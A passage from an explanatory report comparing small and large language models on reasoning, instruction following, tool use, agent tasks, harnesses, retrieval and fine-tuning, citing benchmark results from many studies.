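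Some of the other scores look like measurement failures. Qwen3 8B scored 22% on a set of 500 competition problems, while the older and smaller Qwen2.5 3B scored 66%. Yet Lin and Huang measured Qwen3 8B at 56% on a Harvard–MIT competition. The scoring program may have missed its answers on the 500 problems, or a length limit may have cut them off. A few such results could make reasoning scores look less regular than they are.

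More elaborate reasoning doesn't always help either. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested several methods on five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and detecting sarcasm in tweets. In plain chain of thought, the model reasons once and then answers. In tree of thought, it proposes several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the most promising, which takes many more tokens. In long reasoning, it can write up to 2,048 tokens, which leaves room to check its work.

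The table averages accuracy over the five tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters in total and Kimi-K2 about a trillion, while OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5.2.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Tree of thought | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63% | 70% | 43% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 73% | 68% | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
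| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 82% | 73% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2 | 80% | 81% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

Tree of thought cut Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 20 points, though plain chain of thought raised it by 7. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 also lost accuracy with tree of thought, but only 3 to 6 points. Tree of thought requires a model to evaluate its own ideas, and a model that does this poorly can reject a correct answer it would otherwise have given. Larger models' accuracy varied less across all the methods.

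Long reasoning helped the one small model that Guo and colleagues tested more than it helped three larger ones, although they conclude that it becomes effective only in large models. It raised Qwen3 8B's score by 14 points over direct answers, compared with about 5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 and 1 for GPT-5.2. They report a gain of just 0.3 points for Qwen3 8B because they measure from the 80.4% it scores by taking a majority vote over several chains of thought, rather than the 66.4% it scores when answering directly.

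Long reasoning shrank the gap between Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 12 points to 3. Most of Qwen's gain came from the two tasks on irony and sarcasm, where it had scored below chance, so the result may not carry over to harder problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, did best with no reasoning.

### Paying for more computation at answer time

A user can also give a small model more computation than a large one, by letting it reason for longer or by having it solve the same problem many times.

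In the button game, longer reasoning improved both GPT-OSS models and narrowed the gap between them. Guiomar and colleagues report that at low effort, GPT-OSS 20B succeeded about 46% of the time and GPT-OSS 120B about 52%. At high effort, the models reached about 59% and 61%, so the small model at high effort beat the large one at low effort. Some narrowing was inevitable because no player can average more than 68%.

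One game shows the effect of the extra reasoning. After 15 rounds, button A had given red 3 times out of 4 and button C 5 times out of 7. At low effort, the 20-billion-parameter model miscounted C's red results as two and chose C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results, recounted them, and correctly chose A. The evidence slightly favours A because a green result counts heavily against a button that should be red 90% of the time.

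At high effort, the 20-billion-parameter model wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in each round of button pressing, so a 15-round game took well over 100,000 tokens to choose among four buttons. Button pressing used the most tokens but improved less than the final decision did. More computation helped mainly when the task was to add up evidence the model had already been given.

A model is more likely to solve a problem at least once if it gets several attempts. If it solves the problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

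| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

A user still needs to know which attempt is right. The simplest method is voting, which takes the most common answer, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer. Voting raised Qwen3 8B from 76% to 80% on the classification tasks and lowered Gemma 3 4B from 70% to 68%.

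The alternative is a verifier, a program or another model that judges each attempt. Some problems have nearly perfect verifiers, such as tests that a piece of code must pass, but most don't. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If the small model is right half the time, 95% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it's right 10% of the time, 67% are. If it's right 1% of the time, only 15% are, and picking at random from the accepted solutions does no better after a thousand attempts than after a hundred. The accepted solutions are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where a small model most needs the verifier.

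*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Runze Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model could outscore a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 competition maths problems. The small model explored many partial solutions, and a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps scored them. The large model answered in the ordinary way, without search or a scoring model. The best search method depended on the small model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem.

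Whether sampling many solutions from a small model saves computation depends on the verifier that judges them. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, so a 1-billion-parameter model writing 256 solutions uses about 63% as much computation as a 405-billion-parameter model writing one solution of the same length. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier then reads all 256, the total rises to about five times that of the large model. The small model may still be the practical choice, since it can run on hardware that couldn't hold the large one.

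Some problems stay out of reach for any practical number of attempts. If each of the seven models that nearly always failed AIME problems in the earlier experiments with hints had the same chance on every problem, the best would need about 85 attempts to have an even chance of solving one, and the worst about 1,150. The chances surely vary between problems, so a model would solve a few quickly and perhaps never solve many of the others. Repeated attempts also help little when a problem depends on a fact the model hasn't learned. A model that doesn't know the reaction in a chemistry question may write 256 careful derivations from the same wrong assumption, and a vote among them would only make the error look more certain.

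## Following instructions, using tools and completing long tasks

Following an instruction to reply in under 100 words requires no rare facts and little reasoning, so small models usually do it almost as well as large ones. They fall further behind when a user gives many instructions at once, or when a task has many steps and an early mistake spoils the later ones. On the hardest tests of both kinds, the gap closes again because large models fail too.

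### Single instructions

Most tests of instruction following use requirements that a program can check. The best known, IFEval, has about 500 prompts built from 25 types of requirement, such as a minimum length or a word that must appear three times. Other tests use a second model to judge the reply, and that model can be far too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment with ten instructions at once in which a judge model passed 65.7% of replies and a program passed 21.3%.

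The table gives scores that Qwen published for four sizes of Qwen3.5 and for OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. It lists the advertised sizes, but Wang and Huang found 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters in the three smallest Qwen files.

| Test | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 44.0 | 78.6 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
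| IFBench (harder instructions) | 21.0 | 41.3 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions across a conversation) | 18.9 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (tool calls) | 25.3 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 66.1 | – | – |
| TAU2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 11.6 | 48.8 | 79.9 | 79.1 | – | – |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 4.7 | 25.6 | 57.0 | 63.0 | 30.7 | 50.7 |
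| LongBench v2 (multiple choice on long documents) | 26.1 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 45.6 | 48.2 |

On IFEval, the two GPT-OSS models differ by 0.7 points and the two largest Qwen models by 1.7, but scores drop steeply below 4 billion parameters. According to the copy of the scores in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B*, the smallest model scored 52.1 when it answered directly and 8 points lower when it reasoned first, while the 2-billion-parameter model gained 17 points from reasoning.

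The Llama family shows the same small gap at larger sizes. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B avoided forbidden keywords in 82% of replies and Llama 3.3 70B in 81%. The small model was slightly better at avoiding unsupported superlatives (73% against 69%), while the large one was slightly better at matching a target reading level (81% against 77%). The large model should have had an advantage because Llama 3.3 is a later release.

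### Many instructions at once

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word from a list of 10 to 500. A program counted how many of the exact words appeared. This test, called IFScale, lets researchers add instructions without making any single one harder. The table shows the average share of the words that three OpenAI models included over five runs. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, but nano is again the smallest.

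| Words required | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | Gap, GPT-4.1 to nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 98.8% | 93.2% | 72.8% | 26.0 |
| 100 | 95.4% | 80.0% | 51.6% | 43.8 |
| 250 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 25.7% | 48.3 |
| 500 | 48.9% | 27.2% | 16.2% | 32.7 |

With 50 required words, GPT-4.1 would leave fewer than one out of its report and GPT-4.1 nano would leave out about 14. The gap widens until about 250 required words, then shrinks as GPT-4.1 also begins to leave out most of them.

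The gap peaked at different points in other pairs. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it was widest at 17 points with 50 words and fell to 5 points with 500, because GPT-4o failed early. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, it was still 35 points at 500 words. Among models with published sizes, Llama 4 Maverick (about 400 billion total parameters) led Scout (109 billion) by 21 to 26 points from 50 words onwards, though Maverick's results varied widely between runs.

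These levels are already out of date for the largest models. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that new frontier models reached 100% at 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 apart from one dip. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, also retested three of the original models and got curves similar to those from 2025. It didn't test small models, so its results don't show whether their limit has moved as far.

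Requirements of different kinds give a less clear result. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 constraints from a set of 36, including exact paragraph counts, forbidden letters and tables. On average across 15 models, the chance of meeting any one constraint followed a simple formula:

chance = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Here k is the number of constraints in the request. At eight constraints the formula gives 41%, but models met all eight in only 5.7% of requests. If every model met each constraint independently 41% of the time, fewer than 0.1% of replies would satisfy all eight, so a few strong models probably account for most of the successes, and most models probably scored below 5.7%.

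Size made almost no difference between the only two models from the same generation with published sizes. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of individual constraints and Llama 3.1 70B met 44.6%. They satisfied whole requests 12.4% and 11.6% of the time, and both succeeded less than half the time when a request had two constraints. GPT-5.5 succeeded more than half the time with up to six. Trying five times and keeping the best answer raised a model's limit by only one or two constraints, and asking it to plan first didn't help. Since other families with newer training did far better than Llama, the two Llama models probably shared a weakness that extra parameters couldn't fix.

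### Long documents

A long document poses a similar problem, because the model has to find and use a few relevant details among thousands. The two GPT-OSS models are practically tied on IFEval but 20 points apart on AA-LCR, a long-document test. On AA-LCR, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.0 and the 0.8-billion-parameter one scored 4.7.

These gaps look smaller on LongBench v2. Its questions have four options, so the smallest Qwen model's 26.1% is about what guessing would give. The GPT-OSS gap is only 2.6 points.

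A longer context window, which lets a model accept more text at once, doesn't seem to make up for a model's smaller size. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates and had to report the latest value of each item. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of outdated values grew. Across models, size predicted accuracy but context window length did not.

### Calling a tool

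A tool call is a structured request that a model writes for other software to carry out. An online shop might give its assistant a tool called "refund" that takes an order number and an amount. The model has to choose the tool, fill in both values correctly, and recognise when no tool fits. To score the call, a program compares it with the accepted answers.

*AuditKIT* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of several categories of BFCL, a widely used tool-calling test. The two models did about equally well when a call was needed. The larger model more often made no call when the request had nothing to do with the tools, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

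The gaps between model sizes are larger on harder tests, but uneven. In Qwen's scores, the 9-billion-parameter model leads the 4-billion one by 16 points on BFCL-V4, but the two are level on TAU2-Bench, where a model serves a simulated customer. The 2-billion model is 31 points behind the 4-billion one on TAU2-Bench.

Training for tool use can matter more than size. *Herding CATs* (2026) found that scores rose with size within every model family, but 4-billion-parameter models trained to use tools outscored 27-billion-parameter models without that training. Models below 3 billion parameters sometimes chose the right tool, but couldn't reliably fill in the arguments or carry out several steps in order.

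### A ladder of harder tasks

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, tested how far up a scale of difficulty small models can go. They wrote 30 tasks in six tiers of five, each adding one new demand:

- follow an instruction without tools
- make one tool call
- make two calls, using the first result in the second
- choose the next action according to a result
- combine several sources and resolve conflicts between them
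- carry out a long plan while respecting constraints that apply throughout

Models had between 1 and 10 steps, depending on the tier. All tasks used the same eight tools and a small invented database, so a changing website or a memorised answer couldn't affect the result. To pass, a model had to reach the right final answer through an acceptable sequence of tool calls, without doing anything forbidden, such as inventing a tool.

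Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, plus GPT-5, in 16,542 scored runs. The table gives pass rates for three families and GPT-5.

| Model | No tools | One call | Two calls | Branching | Several sources | Long plan | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80% | 44% | 39% | 4% | 8% | 0% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 76% | 64% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
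| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 96% | 72% | 36% | 9% | 0% | 48% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 72% | 88% | 56% | 16% | 20% | 4% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75% | 84% | 84% | 56% | 16% | 16% | 55% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 24% | 28% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 68% | 96% | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% | 46% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 96% | 72% | 59% | 32% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 98% | 82% | 51% | 42% | 10% | 60% |

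The largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) outscores the smallest (0.6 billion) by 52 points on one call, by about 33 on two calls and on branching, and by almost nothing on the last two tiers, where both nearly always fail. A test made only of long plans would therefore show almost no difference between them.

The 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored below the 8-billion one on every tier. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of one-call tasks but only 16% of two-call tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch in Mistral Small's tool-call format, since every model ran with the same prompt and software.

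They also looked for the smallest model that was reliable enough for each tier, meaning that the bottom of its 95% uncertainty range was above the target. The last column applies the same rule to their published ranges.

| Tier | 60% target | 70% target | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.6B | 0.6B | 4B | 24B |
| One call | 1.7B | 3B | 3B | 4B |
| Two calls | 2B | 2B | none | none |
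| Branching, several sources, long plan | none | none | none | none |

Karmakar and Chatterjee write that a model under 5 billion parameters is enough for the first two tiers at any target up to 90%. For tasks without tools, their own ranges support that only up to 80%. The 2-billion Qwen3.5 qualified for two calls, passing 80% of them, so the limit of 3 billion in *Herding CATs* doesn't hold for every model.

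### The comparison with GPT-5

A small test can miss a real difference between two models, so similar averages don't prove that they are equivalent. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore set a margin of 10 points in advance and would call Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 equivalent only if the whole 90% uncertainty range for their difference lay within it. Across 270 matched runs, Gemma was 0.4 points ahead, with a range from 4.0 behind to 5.1 ahead, so the models met the criterion for equivalence.

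That result depends on the mix of tasks. Gemma's lead comes from the tier without tools, where it passed every run and GPT-5 passed 80%. All nine of GPT-5's failures there were on one task, summarising an incident, where it used technical words that the scoring program didn't recognise. Other models passed this task, but a reader might have accepted GPT-5's summaries. Over the other five tiers, GPT-5 passed about 56% of matched runs and Gemma about 52%.

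GPT-5 and Gemma were formally equivalent on single tool calls. On the next three tiers their pass rates differed by 2 to 9 points, but each uncertainty range was more than 30 points wide, so those results don't show whether the models differ. GPT-5 was clearly ahead only on long plans, where it passed 10% of runs and Gemma passed none. Ministral 3 8B passed 16% of the long-plan runs, although its lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

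The two models failed on long plans in different ways. GPT-5 gave up after some successful calls in 39% of runs, and in another 24% it made at most one call. Gemma used up its steps in 41% of runs, and in 36% it called tools that didn't exist. Doubling GPT-5's step limit helped on just one task, where its successes rose from one in nine to four in nine.

Telling a model explicitly to submit its decision took Ministral 3 8B from no successes to five out of five on one task but did not help four other models. Instructions to plan first, then act, then submit lowered the scores of all four models that received them, by 5 to 33 points.

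Gemma cost about $0.002 per passed task on a desktop Mac, compared with $0.033 for GPT-5, so Gemma is attractive for short, routine calls. The test is weaker evidence about the newest large models because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 when Karmakar and Chatterjee published in May 2026.

### Why long tasks go wrong

Long tasks are hard for several reasons, including that a model must decide what to do and know how to do it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed both difficulties. Models received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, which answered without writing out their reasoning.

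All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models still lasted for many more turns, so the gap in completed tasks widened as tasks got longer, even though the sums never got harder. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. An average accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, because the chance of at least one error grows with each turn.

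Accuracy fell as the conversation went on, partly because the history grew longer and partly because of earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the history, models made more errors afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering were less affected, but larger models were not. Combining several parallel answers from a smaller model didn't reproduce the benefit of using a larger one.

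Tools also produce errors in real tasks, and *BekchiAI* (2026) measured how often models recovered from them. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 74% of such tasks, Gemma 4 26B in 65% and GPT-OSS 120B in 25%, although GPT-OSS was the best of the four models tested at basing its answers on supplied material. Size seems to predict performance better within one model family. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 397 billion parameters long tasks involving images and tools, and the larger ones completed significantly more. Taking more steps didn't reliably lead to more success.

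### The software around the model

A harness is the program that turns a model into an agent. It writes the prompt, provides the tools, runs each call, returns the result and decides when the work is finished. Wang and Huang tested five harnesses with four small models on 18 tasks. A run can exit normally with required files missing, so they checked for missing files and also scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the required work each run left on disk.

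| Model | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-swe-agent | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.75B | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5, 1.9B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Granite 4.2, 3.7B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5, 4.7B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

A model with six times as many parameters scored 0.30 higher in the Mingbird harness and 0.72 higher in the pi harness. The choice of harness changed the score by at least 0.56 at every size, so a comparison of two small models can depend heavily on which one the harness suits.

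Mingbird is Wang and Huang's own harness, designed for small models. The spread also includes mini-swe-agent, which rejects replies without a command in a particular format, a requirement small models often failed. Without mini-swe-agent, the spread is 0.55, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.34. Absolute scores also varied between runs. The smallest model scored 0.66 in Mingbird at first, then 0.50 and 0.43 in two repeats, though Mingbird's lead over goose stayed at about 0.5 in the repeat that included both.

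Much of the difference at the smallest size came from repetition. In one task, the 0.75-billion-parameter model running in pi tried to list a folder 274 times, until the conversation filled its context window. Every attempt failed, and all but one used the same command. In Mingbird, which blocks repeated calls and clears old text, the same model scored 0.79 on that task. Switching off one rule against repetition lowered Mingbird's average score by 0.41 and left eight of the 18 tasks without the required file. The final checks that Mingbird was designed around made little measurable difference.

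Models with more parameters didn't always do better. Granite has almost twice as many parameters as the 1.9-billion Qwen model, but it did worse in OpenCode and goose and better in the other three harnesses. IBM trained Granite differently, and many of its runs hit the time limit. When Wang and Huang gave credit for files those runs had written, Granite was still behind in the same two harnesses.

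It is unclear whether a harness matters more or less as models grow. On a common set of tasks, the spread between the best and worst harness rose from 0.65 to 0.78 as model size increased, while Mingbird's lead over its strongest rival fell from 0.46 to 0.07. Other research on coding agents also has conflicting results on the direction. In one comparison of six harnesses on 100 software repairs, the same model's success rate varied by up to 44 points, and the ranking of three small coding models changed from one harness to another.

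## Tasks on which small models match or beat larger ones

A well-designed harness raises a small model's scores, but larger models usually stay ahead in the same harness. The gap is smallest when the prompt contains the answer, when developers have trained the small model for one narrow task, or when the task is so easy that nearly every model does well. Researchers have also reported questions on which larger models do worse, although some of these reversals may come from how they chose the questions and marked the answers.

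### Looking up a fact instead of recalling it

Small models are weakest on rare facts. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, built a typical system for a flight manual of 406 pages:

1. Software cut the manual into 2,497 short passages.
2. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
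3. When someone asked a question, the embedding model turned it into a list too, and the software picked the five passages with the most similar lists.
4. A language model received the question, the five passages and some instructions, and wrote an answer.

The system uses the language model only in its last step, so a small model gets the same passages as a large one for the same question. Froma and colleagues had 112 people use the system to answer nine questions, with a Llama model of 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. People did significantly worse with the smallest model, but results with the other two did not differ significantly. With about 37 people per model, the trial could have missed a modest difference. People could also rephrase their questions or read the manual themselves, and they did better than the system alone at every model size, so some of the narrowing between models came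 from their own efforts.

Earlier work suggested that small models gain most from retrieval. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) let models retrieve documents only for the kinds of question on which retrieval was more reliable than memory. Models with under 10 billion parameters needed documents for almost every question, while larger ones could often rely on memory.

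In newer tests, retrieval also narrows the gap between small and large models, but not always. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), which used 250 questions about nuclear fusion, retrieval raised a small Gemma 4 model's score from 34.7 to about 49 and GPT-5.4's from 63.2 to about 64, cutting the gap from 28 points to 15. On the medical exams in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without retrieved documents beat every 7-billion-parameter model with them by more than 2 points. Small and large models nearly tie on PubMedQA, a medical test that supplies the relevant abstract with each question.

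### Finding one fact and combining several

Small models answer questions about documents more easily when the answer is in one place. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on documents a program generated from a database of invented facts, so no model could know the answers beforehand. The table gives results for about 32,000 tokens of documents. The last column covers questions the documents didn't answer.

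| Model | Finding one fact | Combining documents | Invented an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (updated version) | 88% | 76% | 26% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96% | 95% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 34% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 73% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 86% | 27% |

The large Qwen model beats the small one by 8 points at finding one fact and by 19 at combining documents, for example to find a total or a count. The gap also grows with the amount of text. At 128,000 tokens, the small model's overall accuracy fell from 79% to 60% and the large one's from 90% to 80%, which widened the gap from 11 points to 20. Size matters less for how often models invent answers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so more often than the 8-billion one.

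A model can also be too small to make much use of a passage. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) gave models from one family the passage that each question was written about. Models with 561 million parameters answered 4% to 9% of the questions correctly, while those with 1.9 to 2.2 billion answered 67% to 72%.

### How well small models use good documents

Pandey (2026) reports much worse results in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was given a passage containing the answer to questions it had failed on its own, it got only 14.6% of them right. On questions it had answered correctly without help, adding the passage lowered its score from 100% to 58%.

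Those figures are hard to reconcile with *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 77% on SQuAD 2.0 and the 72-billion version scored 80%. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage with every question. Strict marking explains part of the difference between the two studies. Pandey's main score counted an answer only if it matched the expected words exactly, so a full sentence correctly naming Canberra as Australia's capital was marked wrong. Accepting such answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%.

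The passages are probably a bigger problem. Pandey searched a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia for passages that contained the words of the answer, and found one for 756 of 1,000 questions. But a passage can contain "Denmark" without giving Jutland's location. Gu and colleagues used another model to check for such coincidences in their own data and dropped about a tenth of the questions that had a matching passage. The share of coincidental matches could well be higher in Pandey's data, since ordinary search put a matching passage in the top 20 results for at most 23% of the questions. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in about a quarter of its failures, sometimes with the explanation that the passage didn't give the answer, which may often have been correct.

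Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental, but found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed little. The fall from 100% to 58% is also partly a result of the method. Pandey selected only questions the model had answered correctly, so changing the prompt could lower the score but not raise it.

Small models have a clear weakness when the document is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered 53% to 73% of questions correctly when they had the right passage. When the passage contained a planted false answer, 60% of their answers repeated it, and only 4% gave the true answer from memory. These figures cover only small models, and a large model might also repeat a planted error, but a small model has fewer stored facts that could contradict the error.

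### Narrow tasks after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned models with 0.36 to 3 billion parameters for relation extraction, which is labelling how two names in a text are connected, for example as a person and their birthplace. They measured quality with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of real relations it found.

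The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 0.83 on seven general tests. On the same tests GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly lower at 0.66. But the large models got only a list of the permitted labels, with no task-specific training or worked examples. One test has 41 types of relation and another has 96, and fine-tuning teaches a model how the people who labelled the data distinguished them. RoBERTa, an older and much simpler kind of model, also beat both large models after fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows how much task-specific training helps, as Christou and Tsoumakas point out.

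Three other studies compare answers in the same way, without counting speed or cost:

- *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (2026) covers writing queries in Cypher, a database language.
- *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) covers classifying 2,000 events from a terrorism database.
- *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) covers sorting text by the kind of safety risk it poses.

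| Task | Small model, fine-tuned | Larger model, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Cypher queries | 71.5% (0.8B), 74.3% (4B) | 78.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Terrorism events | 72.9% (weakest of three) | 65.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Safety risks | 86% (1B) | 83.5% (Llama 70B, shown five examples) |

In the Cypher results, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.9% before fine-tuning, and a 27-billion-parameter model, also without fine-tuning, scored 60.7%. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score by 36 points, well over the initial 23-point gap between the two.

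Small models can lag larger ones even on narrow tasks. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of work on breast cancer pathology reports, describes a test in which Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.0% without fine-tuning, while GPT-4o scored 96.1%, about the same as human annotators.

Fine-tuning both models is a fairer test of size, and its results are mixed. In Christou and Tsoumakas' study, the 0.5-billion and 3-billion Qwen2.5 models scored 0.828 and 0.824 after fine-tuning on the general data, but the larger one was ahead by 0.037 across all the fine-tuning set-ups. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* reports a wider gap between two Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on Japanese clinical notes. The 27-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.906 and the 2-billion one about 0.82. Even after fine-tuning,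 the smaller model was behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.875 with only a few examples in the prompt.

Fine-tuned small models can also be fragile. One 3-billion-parameter model in Christou and Tsoumakas' study scored zero because it wrote out its reasoning where the label belonged. Adding two worked examples to its training and test prompts raised its score to about 0.78 on the general tests.

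### A score that combines accuracy with speed and memory

Cao and colleagues compared 16 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on five language tasks and concluded that models with 0.5 to 3 billion do best on all of them. This conclusion rests on a score they call the Performance-Efficiency Ratio:

score = (accuracy × throughput × memory × latency)^(1/4)

The score multiplies four equally weighted factors: accuracy, throughput (how much a model processes per second), latency (how long each item takes) and memory use per processor. Each factor is rescaled so that the best of the 16 models gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so a model that is worst on any factor gets a total of zero. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used the most memory per processor, so it scored zero on all five tasks, including the three on which it was the most accurate.

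The table compares the accuracy of the model with the best combined score with that of the most accurate model.

| Task | Best combined score | Its accuracy | Most accurate model | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 92% | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 92% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63% | Qwen2.5 72B | 94% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading a passage) | Gemma 2 2B | 68% | Qwen2.5 72B | 80% |
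| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% | Qwen2.5 72B | 68% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58% | Llama 3.1 70B | 92% |

On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gets a combined score of 0.66 and the 70-billion Llama model gets 0.07, although the small model makes about five times as many errors. The 70-billion model gets the full 1 for accuracy, but only 0.002 for throughput and 0.03 for memory. The combined score may be useful to someone with little hardware and a high tolerance for mistakes, but it doesn't show that the two models' answers are equally good.

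The models tie in accuracy only on the film reviews, where the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 91.7% and the 72-billion-parameter model 88.6%. A tie is expected because the test is so easy that both models score near the maximum. The small model's lead is weak evidence that it is better, because some scores on this test probably reflect the format of the reply. Phi-3.5, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 48% on the film reviews, which have only two possible answers, but 91% on the science questions.

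Small models can still be less accurate than larger ones on easy tasks or when given the relevant text, especially outside English. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) compares small and large models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and the larger model was more accurate in all 36 comparisons. The gaps were widest on a reading test with supplied passages and a test of sorting sentences by topic.

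### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 and 2023, researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 tasks from the contest and suggests four causes. Larger models may repeat a memorised phrase when the instructions call for something else, copy undesirable patterns from their training text, answer an easier question hidden inside the real one, or learn the wrong lesson from examples in the prompt.

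*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task of the last kind, hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a bet has an 80% chance of losing $50 and a 20% chance of winning $10. Taking it was a mistake even if the person won. But in every example in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost, so judging by the outcome gives the right answer each time. A model that learns this shortcut fails on the real question, and larger models were more likely to do so.

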